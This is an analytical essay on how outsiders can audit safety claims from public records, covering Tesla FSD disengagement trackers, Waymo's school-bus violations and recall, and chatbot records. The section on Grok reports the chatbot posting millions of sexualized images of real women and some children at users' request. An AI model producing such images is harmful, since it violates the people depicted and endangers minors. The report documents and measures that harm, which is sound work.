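| 14.2 | 1,642 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 35.5% |

Roth considered three explanations for the drop after version 14.1: an influx of new users, a real decline in the software, and too little data on that version. He argues that the software did not get worse, because the share of drives without a critical disengagement "barely moved", from 99.8% to 98.9%. That change looks small, but it means the share of drives with a critical disengagement rose more than fivefold, from 0.2% to 1.1%. This matches the fall in miles between critical disengagements, so it is not evidence that the software held steady.

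Tesla released version 14.2 with a 30-day free trial to about 1.5 million vehicles. If new users take over from the software more readily than enthusiasts do, the figures would drop even if the software were identical. Roth tested this explanation by excluding testers with fewer than 50 miles. The results changed by at most half a percentage point, so he rejected the explanation.

The filter is too weak to support that conclusion. Somebody on a month's free trial can easily drive 50 miles, so the filter leaves many newcomers in the data. Half a percentage point is also a lot when failures are this rare. The filter cut the share of drives with a critical disengagement from 0.6% to 0.2% for version 14.1 but made no difference for version 14.2. Without the filter, the failure rate rose less than twofold from 14.1 to 14.2, so much of the apparent collapse depends on whether the auditor counts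 a few occasional drivers. The percentages are rounded, which makes the exact ratios uncertain, but they do not support Roth's statement that filtering changes nothing.

Roth found no sign that the software declined from version 13 to version 14. To hold the drivers constant, Roth compared the same people across versions, though only 17 of the 387 testers had usable figures for both. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady.

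Following the same drivers is the right idea, but this comparison can't test for the disputed drop within version 14, because it combines all version 14 releases and compares them with version 13. Software that improved greatly in 14.1 and lost half the gain in 14.2 would still look better than version 13. The sample is also too small to be convincing. If each driver's figure were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 12 of 17 would move in the same direction about 14% of the time.

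The 17 drivers are also unrepresentative, as Roth acknowledges. The interface returned a zero for many testers, which Roth took to mean that they had no critical disengagements, and he treated their figures as missing. If he was right about the zeros, the comparison includes only drivers who had a critical disengagement with both versions. It leaves out anyone who went from five to none or from none to five.

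It is doubtful that a zero means no critical disengagements. A person with 50 drives and no critical disengagements would have a figure of 100%, so it is unclear why the interface would return a zero. If the zeros mean something else, such as too little data, Roth's claim that 76% of version 14 records have no critical disengagement is unsupported.

Roth favors the explanation that there was too little data, and that the peak came from a few unusually clean early drives. As support, he cites a very wide confidence interval for version 14.1. But his code gives the interval as 9,138 to 9,388 miles, which is extremely narrow. Getting an interval that narrow from a Poisson count would take about 21,000 critical disengagements over nearly 200 million miles, far more than volunteers could have logged. It is unclear what the interval does measure, but it cannot show that the data were sparse.

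Chance variation in a small count may not be enough to explain the drop either. Suppose the peak came from a single critical disengagement in 9,263 miles. At version 14.2's rate, drivers would have averaged 5.6 critical disengagements over that distance, and the chance of one or none would be about 2%. Such a result is less surprising because people singled out the version with the highest figure, but it would still take a lot of luck.

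An earlier snapshot raises more doubt. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported that in October 2025 the tracker showed 732 miles per critical disengagement for version 14, with just over 4,000 miles logged, which implies five or six critical disengagements. If all of them had stayed in the figures, version 14.1 would have needed at least 46,000 miles of driving to reach 9,263 miles per critical disengagement, far more than a handful of drives. The 50-mile filter may have removed some of them, or Martinez may have corrected the entries. To find out, an outsider would need the number of miles and critical disengagements behind each figure, and Roth's article gives neither.

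The most plausible explanation is a combination of a small early group that drove unusually well, the effect of the filter, and luck. Roth's evidence does not rule out a real decline between 14.1 and 14.2. To test for one, an auditor would need the raw counts for people who drove both versions.

The longer-term improvement is easier to believe. Roth estimates that version 14 is five to eight times as good as version 13, although the figures in his code imply about four times for versions 14.2 and 14.3. Some of this gain could still come from drivers watching less closely and so logging fewer mistakes. An Electrek writer who had warned about overreliance for years admitted to becoming more complacent with version 14.

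Roth does accept that one later version, 14.3.2, got worse. Drives with any disengagement roughly doubled in version 14.3, while critical disengagements stayed about as rare as before. He blames a rewrite of the software's compiler and notes that version 14.3.3 was already recovering. But by his account, version 14.3.2 also introduced structured logging of the reasons for disengagements, which might have led people to record more of them. According to the website TeslaOracle, version 14.3.3 added a live display of the miles since the last intervention. This gives drivers with a long streak a new reason not to touch the wheel. Either change could have moved the figures in the direction Roth observed, even if the car drove no differently.

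Like the Dawn Project, Roth extrapolated the trend. He projects that FSD will reach 48,000 miles per critical disengagement around 2031. He derived that threshold from the point at which Waymo reportedly removed its safety drivers. The projection uses six data points and gives the latest about half the weight. It also assumes that volunteers will still log critical disengagements in 2031 as they do now, even though each of them might by then see one only every few years.

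### Professional testers and the same software

AMCI Testing's *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards* (2024) offers a check on the tracker because the testing company used paid drivers who followed a fixed rule for when to intervene. They had to take over whenever the car put its occupants, other motorists or the public at risk. They drove more than 1,000 miles with versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 on city streets, rural highways, mountain roads and freeways, and intervened over 75 times, or once every 13 miles.

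This rule is close to the tracker's definition of a critical disengagement, but the results were very different. Over more than 14,000 miles with version 12.5.1, owners reported a critical disengagement every 174 miles, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions*. Even counting takeovers of every kind, they reported one only every 31 miles. Chance cannot explain a thirteenfold gap between two records with roughly 75 to 80 events each.

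The roads probably explain some of the difference. AMCI deliberately included mountain roads, and its releases do not break the miles down by road type. Owners also know their usual routes and may switch FSD off before a place where it tends to fail. Drivers' judgment may explain the rest. AMCI's testers were looking for danger, whereas an owner who has seen the car hesitate at a junction many times may no longer consider the hesitation unsafe.

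Each figure depends on a particular set of roads and drivers, so neither is the failure rate of FSD in general. The gap between them is about three times as large as the improvement from version 13 to version 14 in Roth's data. An auditor who compared AMCI's result for one version with the tracker's result for the next could therefore report a large improvement even if the software had not changed.

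AMCI's method would work well for comparing versions if the company repeated it with the same routes and drivers. At about 75 interventions per 1,000 miles, a second test of the same length would probably detect a halved rate. AMCI ran another evaluation of more than 1,000 miles in 2026, only in fair weather. Cannon (2026), in *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger*, reports that the testers found much better control of the car but also navigation errors that forced them to take over. The article doesn't give the number of interventions, so an auditor has a professional opinion that FSD has improved but no rate to compare with the one from 2024.

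A few runs can be enough to identify behavior that a system repeats consistently. AMCI found that FSD version 12.5.1 began moving toward a freeway exit 0.2 miles before the ramp, which its testers already considered too late, and that version 12.5.3 waited until 0.1 miles. Anyone with both versions could check this in an afternoon. Other failures were much less regular. AMCI's testers saw FSD handle the same stretch of road many times and then fail there for no apparent reason, so one successful pass through a difficult junction is weak evidence that FSD handles it reliably.

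### What owners gain by posting

In many of the best-known FSD videos, an owner tries the same difficult place with each new version. In September 2021, the YouTuber Galileo Russell filmed five attempts to drive under Seattle's monorail, whose supports stand in the middle of the road. He was impressed with version 10, but during one attempt the car swerved toward pedestrians in a crosswalk and he had to take the wheel, as Vice's *How Tesla's 'Self-Driving' Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* recounts. A critic posted that moment on Twitter, where it spread widely. Russell deleted his video and told viewers that he would be more selective from then on.

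Russell and other early testers had several reasons to protect Tesla. The company chose them, apparently for their loyalty, and could withdraw their access at any time. Most posted referral links that earned them benefits such as free charging when somebody used one. Several told Vice that they feared losing access to the software more than being sued over their non-disclosure agreement. Some did not want to make Tesla look bad.

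Such motives can distort a comparison between versions if they grow stronger over time. Of the 15 version 10 videos that the Dawn Project graded, 13 date from October 2021, after Russell had announced his new policy. If other testers also became more cautious after seeing what happened to him, critical errors would have become rarer on YouTube even if the software had not changed.

A lot of footage is missing for a more ordinary reason. Rafael Santoni, another tester with a YouTube channel, said he left at least 90% of his testing unpublished because editing it would be too much work. An auditor who asked him for the raw files might learn more than from everything he had posted. The files would at least show whether the published footage was typical of his testing, though they would still come from a driver who isn't typical. While Russell was praising version 10, an owner in Rhode Island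 published an 18-minute video in which she had to intervene several times a minute, and she complained that version 10 failed at things the previous version could do.

### Routes that Tesla may have fixed first

Even complete and honest footage from popular channels could exaggerate how much FSD has improved. In July 2024, Business Insider reported that Tesla had given special attention to routes driven by Musk and by influencers who post FSD videos. According to Electrek (2024), the reporters had spoken with more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one anonymously. The employees said Tesla gave these drivers' data "VIP" treatment when looking for problems to fix.

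John Bernal, a former Autopilot tester and the only employee named, said he had tested FSD on San Francisco's Lombard Street after a YouTuber showed it failing there. Notebookcheck reports that Chuck Cook, another well-known tester, said Tesla's test drivers often visited his neighborhood.

This would undermine one of the better corrections for selection bias, which is to follow the same owners on the same routes. Suppose FSD fails on 10% of attempts at every junction. Tesla then works on 20 junctions that appear in popular videos until the failure rate there is 1%, while the rest stay at 10%. Even if the owners were entirely honest and filmed every attempt, their videos would show a tenfold improvement that hardly any other driver would experience.

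Some local work is meant to fix real problems rather than for show. Tesla noticed that drivers were often taking over in San Francisco's Sunset district, where cars hesitated on left turns. It sent dozens of test drivers there and had engineers prepare quick updates, a former employee told The Information. Fixing the places with the most takeovers is a sensible way to improve a product, and some fixes will help on similar streets elsewhere. But places where owners once recorded many failures are then likely to improve faster than the average road.

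An auditor can test for local tuning by adding unpublished routes and owners without an audience. If FSD improves as much on those routes as on the well-known ones, local tuning explains little of the change. If the well-known routes improve much more, the auditor should estimate the general improvement from the unpublished ones, again excluding any place chosen because FSD had failed there.

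## School-bus cameras and the test of Waymo's software fix

Tesla owners decide what to film, and Tesla may know where they film it. The public school district in Austin, Texas, has records that avoid both problems, though only for one kind of mistake. All 519 of its buses carry cameras that film vehicles driving past while children get on or off. In November 2025, Waymo updated the software in its driverless taxis because some had been passing stopped school buses. The cameras were already running, so outsiders had an unusually good chance to check Waymo's claim that it had fixed the problem.

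### How a bus camera makes a record

When a Texas school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait. The district installed cameras in 2024 to catch drivers who don't stop, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

A police official describes the three-step process in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Software on the bus flags a possible violation and sends the footage to BusPatrol, the company that supplies the cameras. BusPatrol's staff discard clips that do not appear to show an offense under Texas law. The district's police review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a driverless taxi is Waymo.

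School-bus camera footage avoids most of the choices that distort owners' videos. No passenger decides whether to record the trip, and Waymo cannot keep the footage private. The buses also follow their own timetable, so nobody picks a route because Waymo does well or badly there.

The cameras also record violations that no witness reports. Bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars passing them, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district discovered the violations only when an incident in Atlanta prompted it to review its video. Because the footage went back to August, publicity could not have affected what the cameras captured in the first weeks. In Atlanta, by contrast, reports depend on someone seeing the violation happen, as the self-driving safety researcher Phil Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo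 School Bus Incidents*. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, but Waymo's cars did not necessarily behave better there than in Austin.

The counts could still be biased, since the software may miss some violations and reviewers might have become stricter with Waymo's cars once the story was in the news. Counts from January 2026 also differ slightly, with the district reporting 24 violations, Education Week (2026) 23, and a local television station at least 22 on video. But a second reviewer could settle borderline cases by watching the clips, which isn't possible with an entry in an owner's trip log.

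The larger limitation is that the cameras cover only one behavior, so they can't show, for example, whether an update made Waymo's cars worse at crosswalks. The district's list also includes only violations, in which a vehicle failed to stop or failed to stay stopped, so it doesn't count the Waymo cars that waited correctly.

### From one video to a recall

In the Atlanta incident, on September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped bus from a side street and paused. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. WXIA, a local television station, aired a video of the incident (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*).

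NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident. But the agency concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before, based on its discussions with Waymo and the roughly two million miles Waymo's cars were driving each week. Austin's footage soon showed earlier incidents.

On November 5, Waymo told the Austin district in a letter that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district's lawyers replied on November 20 with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), which lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a student had just crossed in front of a Waymo car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus.

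The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road when children were traveling to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The refusal makes the later violation counts easier to interpret, because suspending service during those hours would have reduced violations whether or not the software had improved.

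In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the corrected software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of certain vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The fix gave waiting priority over getting out of the way.

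If this explanation is right, an update introduced the fault. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the faulty release, so those miles could not have revealed the fault.

Waymo's explanation may not account for every violation the cameras recorded. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for incidents between September 25 and November 14. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations are not among them. Some of those may have had a different cause, which the main fix would not have addressed. The district could test the explanation with footage from before the August release, if it kept any. If the explanation is right, that footage should contain few violations relative to how often Waymo's cars met stopped buses.

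### Which violations test the fix

The five cars that committed violations after Waymo's letter of November 5 may all still have been running the old software. Waymo installed the fix gradually between November 5 and November 17, and the last of the 19 violations was on November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The five incidents contradict the assurance in Waymo's letter, but they do not show that the fix failed. To test the fix, an auditor has to look at violations after November 17.

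The first public violation after the software fix came on December 1. A Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students and had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists new videos from December 11, 12 and 19 and a citation from January 12, which brought the total to 24.

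At least two more incidents followed. One happened on January 14 and the other on March 25, while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

Any one of these videos refutes the claim that Waymo's cars no longer passed stopped buses. Determining whether they did so less often requires comparing rates. The table counts only weeks when school was in session, and these counts are approximate because they assume the usual holidays.

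| Period | School weeks | Known violations in Austin | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 17, 2025 | 13 | 19 | 1.5 |
| November 18, 2025, to January 14, 2026 | 5.5 | 6 | 1.1 |
| January 15 to March 31, 2026 | 9 | at least 1 | at least 0.1 |
| April 1 to early November 2026 | 20 | no citations, according to Waymo | 0 |

In the first weeks after the fix, the violation rate fell by about a quarter. With so few events, the 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 0.3 to 1.9, so the fix could have prevented most violations or none.

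Even the one-quarter drop depends on how the auditor treats the days when Waymo was installing the software. Five of the 19 violations happened on those days. Without those days, the earlier rate was about 1.2 per week, hardly different from the 1.1 that followed. An auditor could defend including or excluding them, since only some cars had the new software then. Waymo could remove the ambiguity by stating which version the car in each of the five violations was running.

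Comparing the weekly figures is also fair only if Waymo's cars met stopped buses about as often before the fix as after it, but the number of these encounters in Austin is not public. Waymo's chief safety officer told a local television station in January that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week. That figure is national and may include moving buses.

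In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running at the time of each incident. With both answers for Austin, an auditor could calculate violations per encounter for each version.

Without them, fleet size is a rough substitute, and Waymo's fleet was changing in size. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo had 2,000 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system, while the December recall covered 3,067. *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026) describes a separate recall in May 2026 that covered 3,791 vehicles of the fifth and sixth generations. These are national totals, so they don't show how many cars were in Austin. If the number there grew by a third after the fix, the drop of a quarter in violations per week would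 be a drop of about 44% per car. If Waymo moved cars from Austin to other cities, there may have been no improvement per car.

### NHTSA's count and Austin's count

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 fifth-generation vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate and can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall. Opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

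*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article from the news site Bot Mutiny, describes the agency's filing. In the filing, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and states that most of those it identified in the first investigation happened after November 17, 2025. Austin's public record, by contrast, lists 19 violations before that date and at least seven after it.

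Both can be true, because the two counts cover different events. Austin's list contains violations that its own police confirmed. NHTSA had asked Waymo for any alleged case nationwide of a car passing a school bus that was about to load, loading or finishing loading, or that had its stop arm out. Waymo's own monitoring also finds events that outsiders miss. The first event the company attributed to the fault, on September 22, led to no citation.

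The periods also differ in length. If the incidents began with the 2025 school year and NHTSA counted them until it opened the query, its data would cover about 13 school weeks before the fix and 35 after it. At a constant weekly rate, nearly three-quarters of the incidents would fall after the fix. Even if the rate had dropped by 60% after the fix, more than half still would. NHTSA's "majority" therefore shows that the problem continued on a substantial scale, but the fix could still have made a difference.

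Outside Austin, people may also have become more likely to report a pass after reading about the problem, much as publicity increases reports of a drug's side effects. This would raise the count after the fix even if the cars behaved the same. Fleet growth explains less than it might seem to, because the query covers only fifth-generation vehicles. The 2,895 vehicles it covers are nearly three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026), and slightly fewer than the company had recalled a year earlier.

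Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors matters, because NHTSA's summary marks both the number of incidents Waymo reported and the total as confidential. A majority could mean 14 of 27 or 140 of 150. The summary lists eight traffic citations from the Austin district. Bot Mutiny found no explanation for why this is so far below the 19 violations in news reports. The eight may be citations from after the fix, since at least seven violations from that period are public, but this is a guess.

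### Who made the mistake on January 12

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator that can issue recommendations but cannot order recalls, is also investigating the Austin incidents. Its preliminary account of one of them, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), includes information that an outsider could not have learned from the bus video.

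At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on a road with two through lanes each way. It was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on the far side of the road. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant, a person who can advise the cars, a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another vehicle passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No," and the Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out.

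The car in the video had stopped and requested help, and it moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. The footage shows the car stopping and then moving off too early, which is also how Waymo described the fault it had recalled, so an auditor with only the footage could reasonably have concluded that the same fault had returned. Either cause results in a real violation, but the remedies would differ. The wrong answer might call for better training of assistants, a clearer video feed, or a rule that a car keeps waiting whenever it detects a stop arm.

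Whether the January 12 incident counts as a failure of the fix depends on what Waymo claims. If Waymo claims that its taxi service no longer passes stopped buses, the incident counts against that claim, because the remote assistants are part of the service. If it claims only that the software no longer mistakes waiting for blocking, the incident is weak evidence either way. The software may still be partly at fault, since it was uncertain about a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms.

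The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigation's findings so far. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account covers the remote assistant's role in only this one incident. Neither a wrong answer from an assistant nor a software fault should be assumed to explain the December videos.

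### Waymo's record since March

Waymo replied to the recall query that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not check this. But the claim about citations is precise enough for an outsider to test, because the Austin district's police issue the citations there and have their own records.

If the claim is true, chance cannot explain the change in Austin. At the rate recorded before the fix, Waymo's cars would have committed about 30 violations there in the 20 or so school weeks between the end of March and early November. By the rule of three, zero violations in that time puts the upper limit on the new rate at 0.15 per week, a tenth of the old rate.

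Some of that drop could come from fewer encounters, because Waymo's cars have fewer chances to pass stopped buses if the buses stop in fewer places. Univision's *Austin ISD cambiará sus rutas de autobús escolar este año* (2026) reported that the district planned to replace neighborhood bus stops for middle and high school students with central ones in August 2026. *Austin ISD restores neighborhood bus stops for middle schoolers* (Shen, 2026) reported that the district then brought back the neighborhood stops for middle schoolers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because about eight of the 20 weeks came before the summer holidays, and some 12 violations would have been expected in those weeks alone.

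Waymo could also have reduced encounters by routing its cars away from buses. Koopman mentions this option but, as far as he knew, the company had not taken it by early 2026. If it has done so since, children would be safer, but the cars would be no better at recognizing a stopped bus. An auditor could look for such a change by counting how often Waymo's cars appear near the buses in continuous footage, if the district keeps any.

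An improvement in the spring would not prove that the November fix had worked. Violations continued at about one a week until mid-January, so a later change probably stopped them. School Bus Fleet reported that by March, Waymo was working with the district on tests of how stop-arm lights behave. Waymo may also have changed the software again or retrained its remote assistants. The evidence against its November assurance is therefore strong. Its November 2026 claim is plausible, but confirming it would require the district's records.

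### The comparison with human drivers

According to Koopman, Waymo has maintained that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses even before it improved them. He roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Human drivers commit far more of the violations, but there are also far more human drivers. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 citations between August 2025 and when Waymo's total stood at 19.

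Based on these two numbers, Waymo accounted for about one citation in 350. If Waymos also made up one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they passed buses as often as the average driver did. If they made up a smaller share, they did worse. Koopman's factor of ten would be right if they made up about one in 3,500.

The total for human drivers is uncertain too. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that drivers pass its buses a little over 7,000 times a year, which is hard to reconcile with 6,700 citations in a few months. If the 7,000 were spread evenly over the school year, drivers would have passed buses about 2,500 times in the 13 weeks before the fix, and the break-even point would be about one vehicle in 130. That would make Waymo's record look worse, because its cars would have to make up a larger share of vehicles for their passing rate to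 match the average driver's.

An auditor could estimate how common Waymos were among the vehicles that met stopped buses by counting both in a sample of continuous footage. The count should include only streets where Waymo operates, because the buses also run elsewhere. It should also separate wide roads from narrow ones, since drivers may be more likely to pass a bus when it is several lanes away. On January 12, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had no connection to Waymo, but one stop on a four-lane road cannot show how often people break the rule across the city.

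## Chatbot records: public posts, donated conversations and session logs

The Austin bus cameras recorded Waymo's violations but not how often its cars encountered a stopped bus. Chatbot records can be more complete because a saved conversation includes the user's requests as well as the system's answers, so an auditor with whole conversations can count the requests the system handled well along with those it didn't. But most conversations are private, so outsiders mainly see those that take place in public, those that users donate, and those stored on users' own computers.

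### Grok's public images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when a user mentions its account in a post. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to alter photos of women and children, for example by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

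Three organizations estimated what share of the images were sexual. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the European non-profit AI Forensics, used 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 Grok-generated images, collected without selecting for content. At The New York Times, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether these were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample from more than 4.6 million public images and classified it with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

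| | AI Forensics | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images | December 25 to January 1 | January 1 to 7 | December 29 to January 8 or 9 |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | People in "minimal attire" | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of anyone, including people in swimwear |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |

With samples this large, chance accounts for less than one percentage point of the gap between 41% and 65%, and differences in definitions account for more. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so about 43% of its images showed a woman dressed that way, which is close to the Times' figure. Because the definitions differ, comparing one group's result for January with another's for February would be unreliable.

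The estimates for children are less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated from these that Grok had posted about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could widen it. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to judge ages, and a model can easily misjudge whether a person is 17 or 19.

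### Why the share fell on X

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that by January 13 and 14, fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire. The brief does not give the size of this later sample, but even 100 images would be enough to rule out chance. The result is good evidence that the images Grok posted on X had changed, but weaker evidence that xAI had fixed Grok, because at least three other things could have lowered the share.

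One possible reason the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from 53% to 10% is that its users changed. On January 8 or 9, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the limit and made almost all of them afterward. If only 10% of verified users' images had ever shown people in minimal attire, the share among other users' images must have been about 65%. Excluding those users would then have cut the overall share from 53% to 10% even if Grok handled every request as before. AI Forensics could test this by comparing verified users' images from before and after the limit.

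People may also have asked for fewer such images. By mid-January several governments had opened investigations, and Musk had warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences. Because requests on X are public, an auditor can account for this by calculating the share of requests of a given kind that Grok fulfilled. Conger and colleagues did not report this share, but they did find direct evidence that Grok's handling of requests had changed. After X announced further restrictions in mid-January, Grok largely ignored requests to dress women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

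Deletions could also have contributed to the drop. Only 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on January 15, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. If X had removed 71% of all images of people in minimal attire before an auditor collected them, and no other images, the share would have dropped from 53% to about 25%. To reach 10% by deletion alone, X would have had to remove about 90% of them. That seems unlikely for images of adults in swimwear that were at most a few days old. An auditor can avoid the problem by collecting images within minutes of posting and checking later which have disappeared.

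None of this evidence covers Grok's app and website, where people use it in private. Conger and colleagues report that the restrictions did not extend to either. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions reports that the app continued to undress real people in photos after X restricted the feature. AI Forensics found that the website produced far more explicit material than the account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Most of the 2,000 user conversations with Grok that it analyzed contained nudity or sexual activity. Its brief does not explain how it chose them, so they can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are.

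The fall on X doesn't show that people made fewer sexual images with Grok overall, because some who could no longer make them on X may have moved to the app. The fall still matters, because strangers could see the images on X, and the women in them were often being targeted in replies to their own posts.

### What public threads leave out

Even a complete archive of Grok's public replies would be a poor guide to its private use. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) collects about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. Users mostly asked Grok to decide who was right in political arguments, such as those over Nigerian elections or vaccine safety. Technical questions and creative writing, which are typical of private chats, were less prominent. An auditor could use the threads to study how Grok handles heated public disputes, but would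 learn little about how it answers a private question about a rash.

The collection method also limits which failures auditors can find in the archive. The researchers retrieved threads that Grok had started or replied to, so requests it ignored are missing unless it answered something else in the same thread. Auditors therefore cannot calculate how often Grok refuses by staying silent, which is how it came to treat most bikini requests in January 2026. To protect users' privacy, Migliarini and colleagues published identification numbers instead of the posts themselves, so anyone who wants the text has to download it from X. Less of it will be available over time as posts are deleted, including offensive replies that an auditor would want to examine.

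### Conversations exchanged for free access

Researchers studying private conversations have often used WildChat, a public collection of several million exchanges. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models through a chatbot on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI software. In return, users agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. Because this chatbot was separate from ChatGPT, its instructions and filters may have differed, and a failure recorded in WildChat may not occur in ChatGPT.

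WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from a random sample of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, and found that the WildChat conversations resembled those of the most active Copilot users. In its later months, WildChat also contained huge numbers of nearly identical prompts, for tasks such as translation, that probably came from automated programs. Hicke and Tomlinson removed most of these by excluding all conversations from September 2024 onward.

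Even with those months excluded, people used the two chatbots for different tasks, and the differences grew. Requests to generate text rose from 6% to 12% of conversations in Copilot and from 23% to 55% in WildChat. The share of more complex research tasks rose in Copilot but fell in WildChat.

Like a change in the mix of drivers, such shifts can look like a change in the system. Suppose a chatbot's rate of serious mistakes stays at 10% for text-generation tasks and 2% for all others. With WildChat's changing mix of tasks, its overall error rate would rise from 3.8% to 6.4%, but with Copilot's, only from 2.5% to 2.9%.

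Hicke and Tomlinson also followed individual Copilot users over time and found that their behavior changed little. Most of the overall change came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. This is encouraging for auditors who want to compare versions by following the same people, but the evidence comes from Microsoft's own account data. WildChat, by contrast, identifies users only by a hashed IP address, which several people may share and which can change for the same person.

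### Histories that people donate afterward

WildChat's users knew that researchers would publish what they wrote, which may have made them more careful. Researchers can avoid this by asking people to donate conversations they have already had. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants used their right under European data protection law to request their ChatGPT histories and then donated them. They received $5 for their conversations and a few dollars more for a survey and other files.

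The 300 histories contain 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Each record gives the date and the model that produced the answer. An auditor needs this information to compare versions, and owners' driving videos often lack it. Participants exchanged an average of six pairs of messages per conversation with ChatGPT, compared with 2.6 for a sample of the most active WildChat users, chosen by the same minimum activity.

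The participants are still not typical of ChatGPT's users. They had to have at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the study leaves out people who quit early after a bad experience. Men made up 61% of the participants, and only four participants were 65 or older. People could also delete embarrassing conversations before requesting their data, or decline to take part because of them.

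An auditor can use such histories to estimate how often a behavior occurs among regular users who are willing to donate them, and whether it became more common with a new model. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which a participant followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with most of the rise after the release of GPT-4o. But longer conversations alone could produce a similar rise, because they give people more chances to follow a suggestion. If people followed a suggestion in 5% of exchanges, they would follow at least one in about 10% of two-exchange conversations and 46% of twelve-exchange conversations. To find out whether GPT-4o steered people more, an auditor should count its suggestions per exchange and compare how the same person used it and the earlier model for similar tasks.

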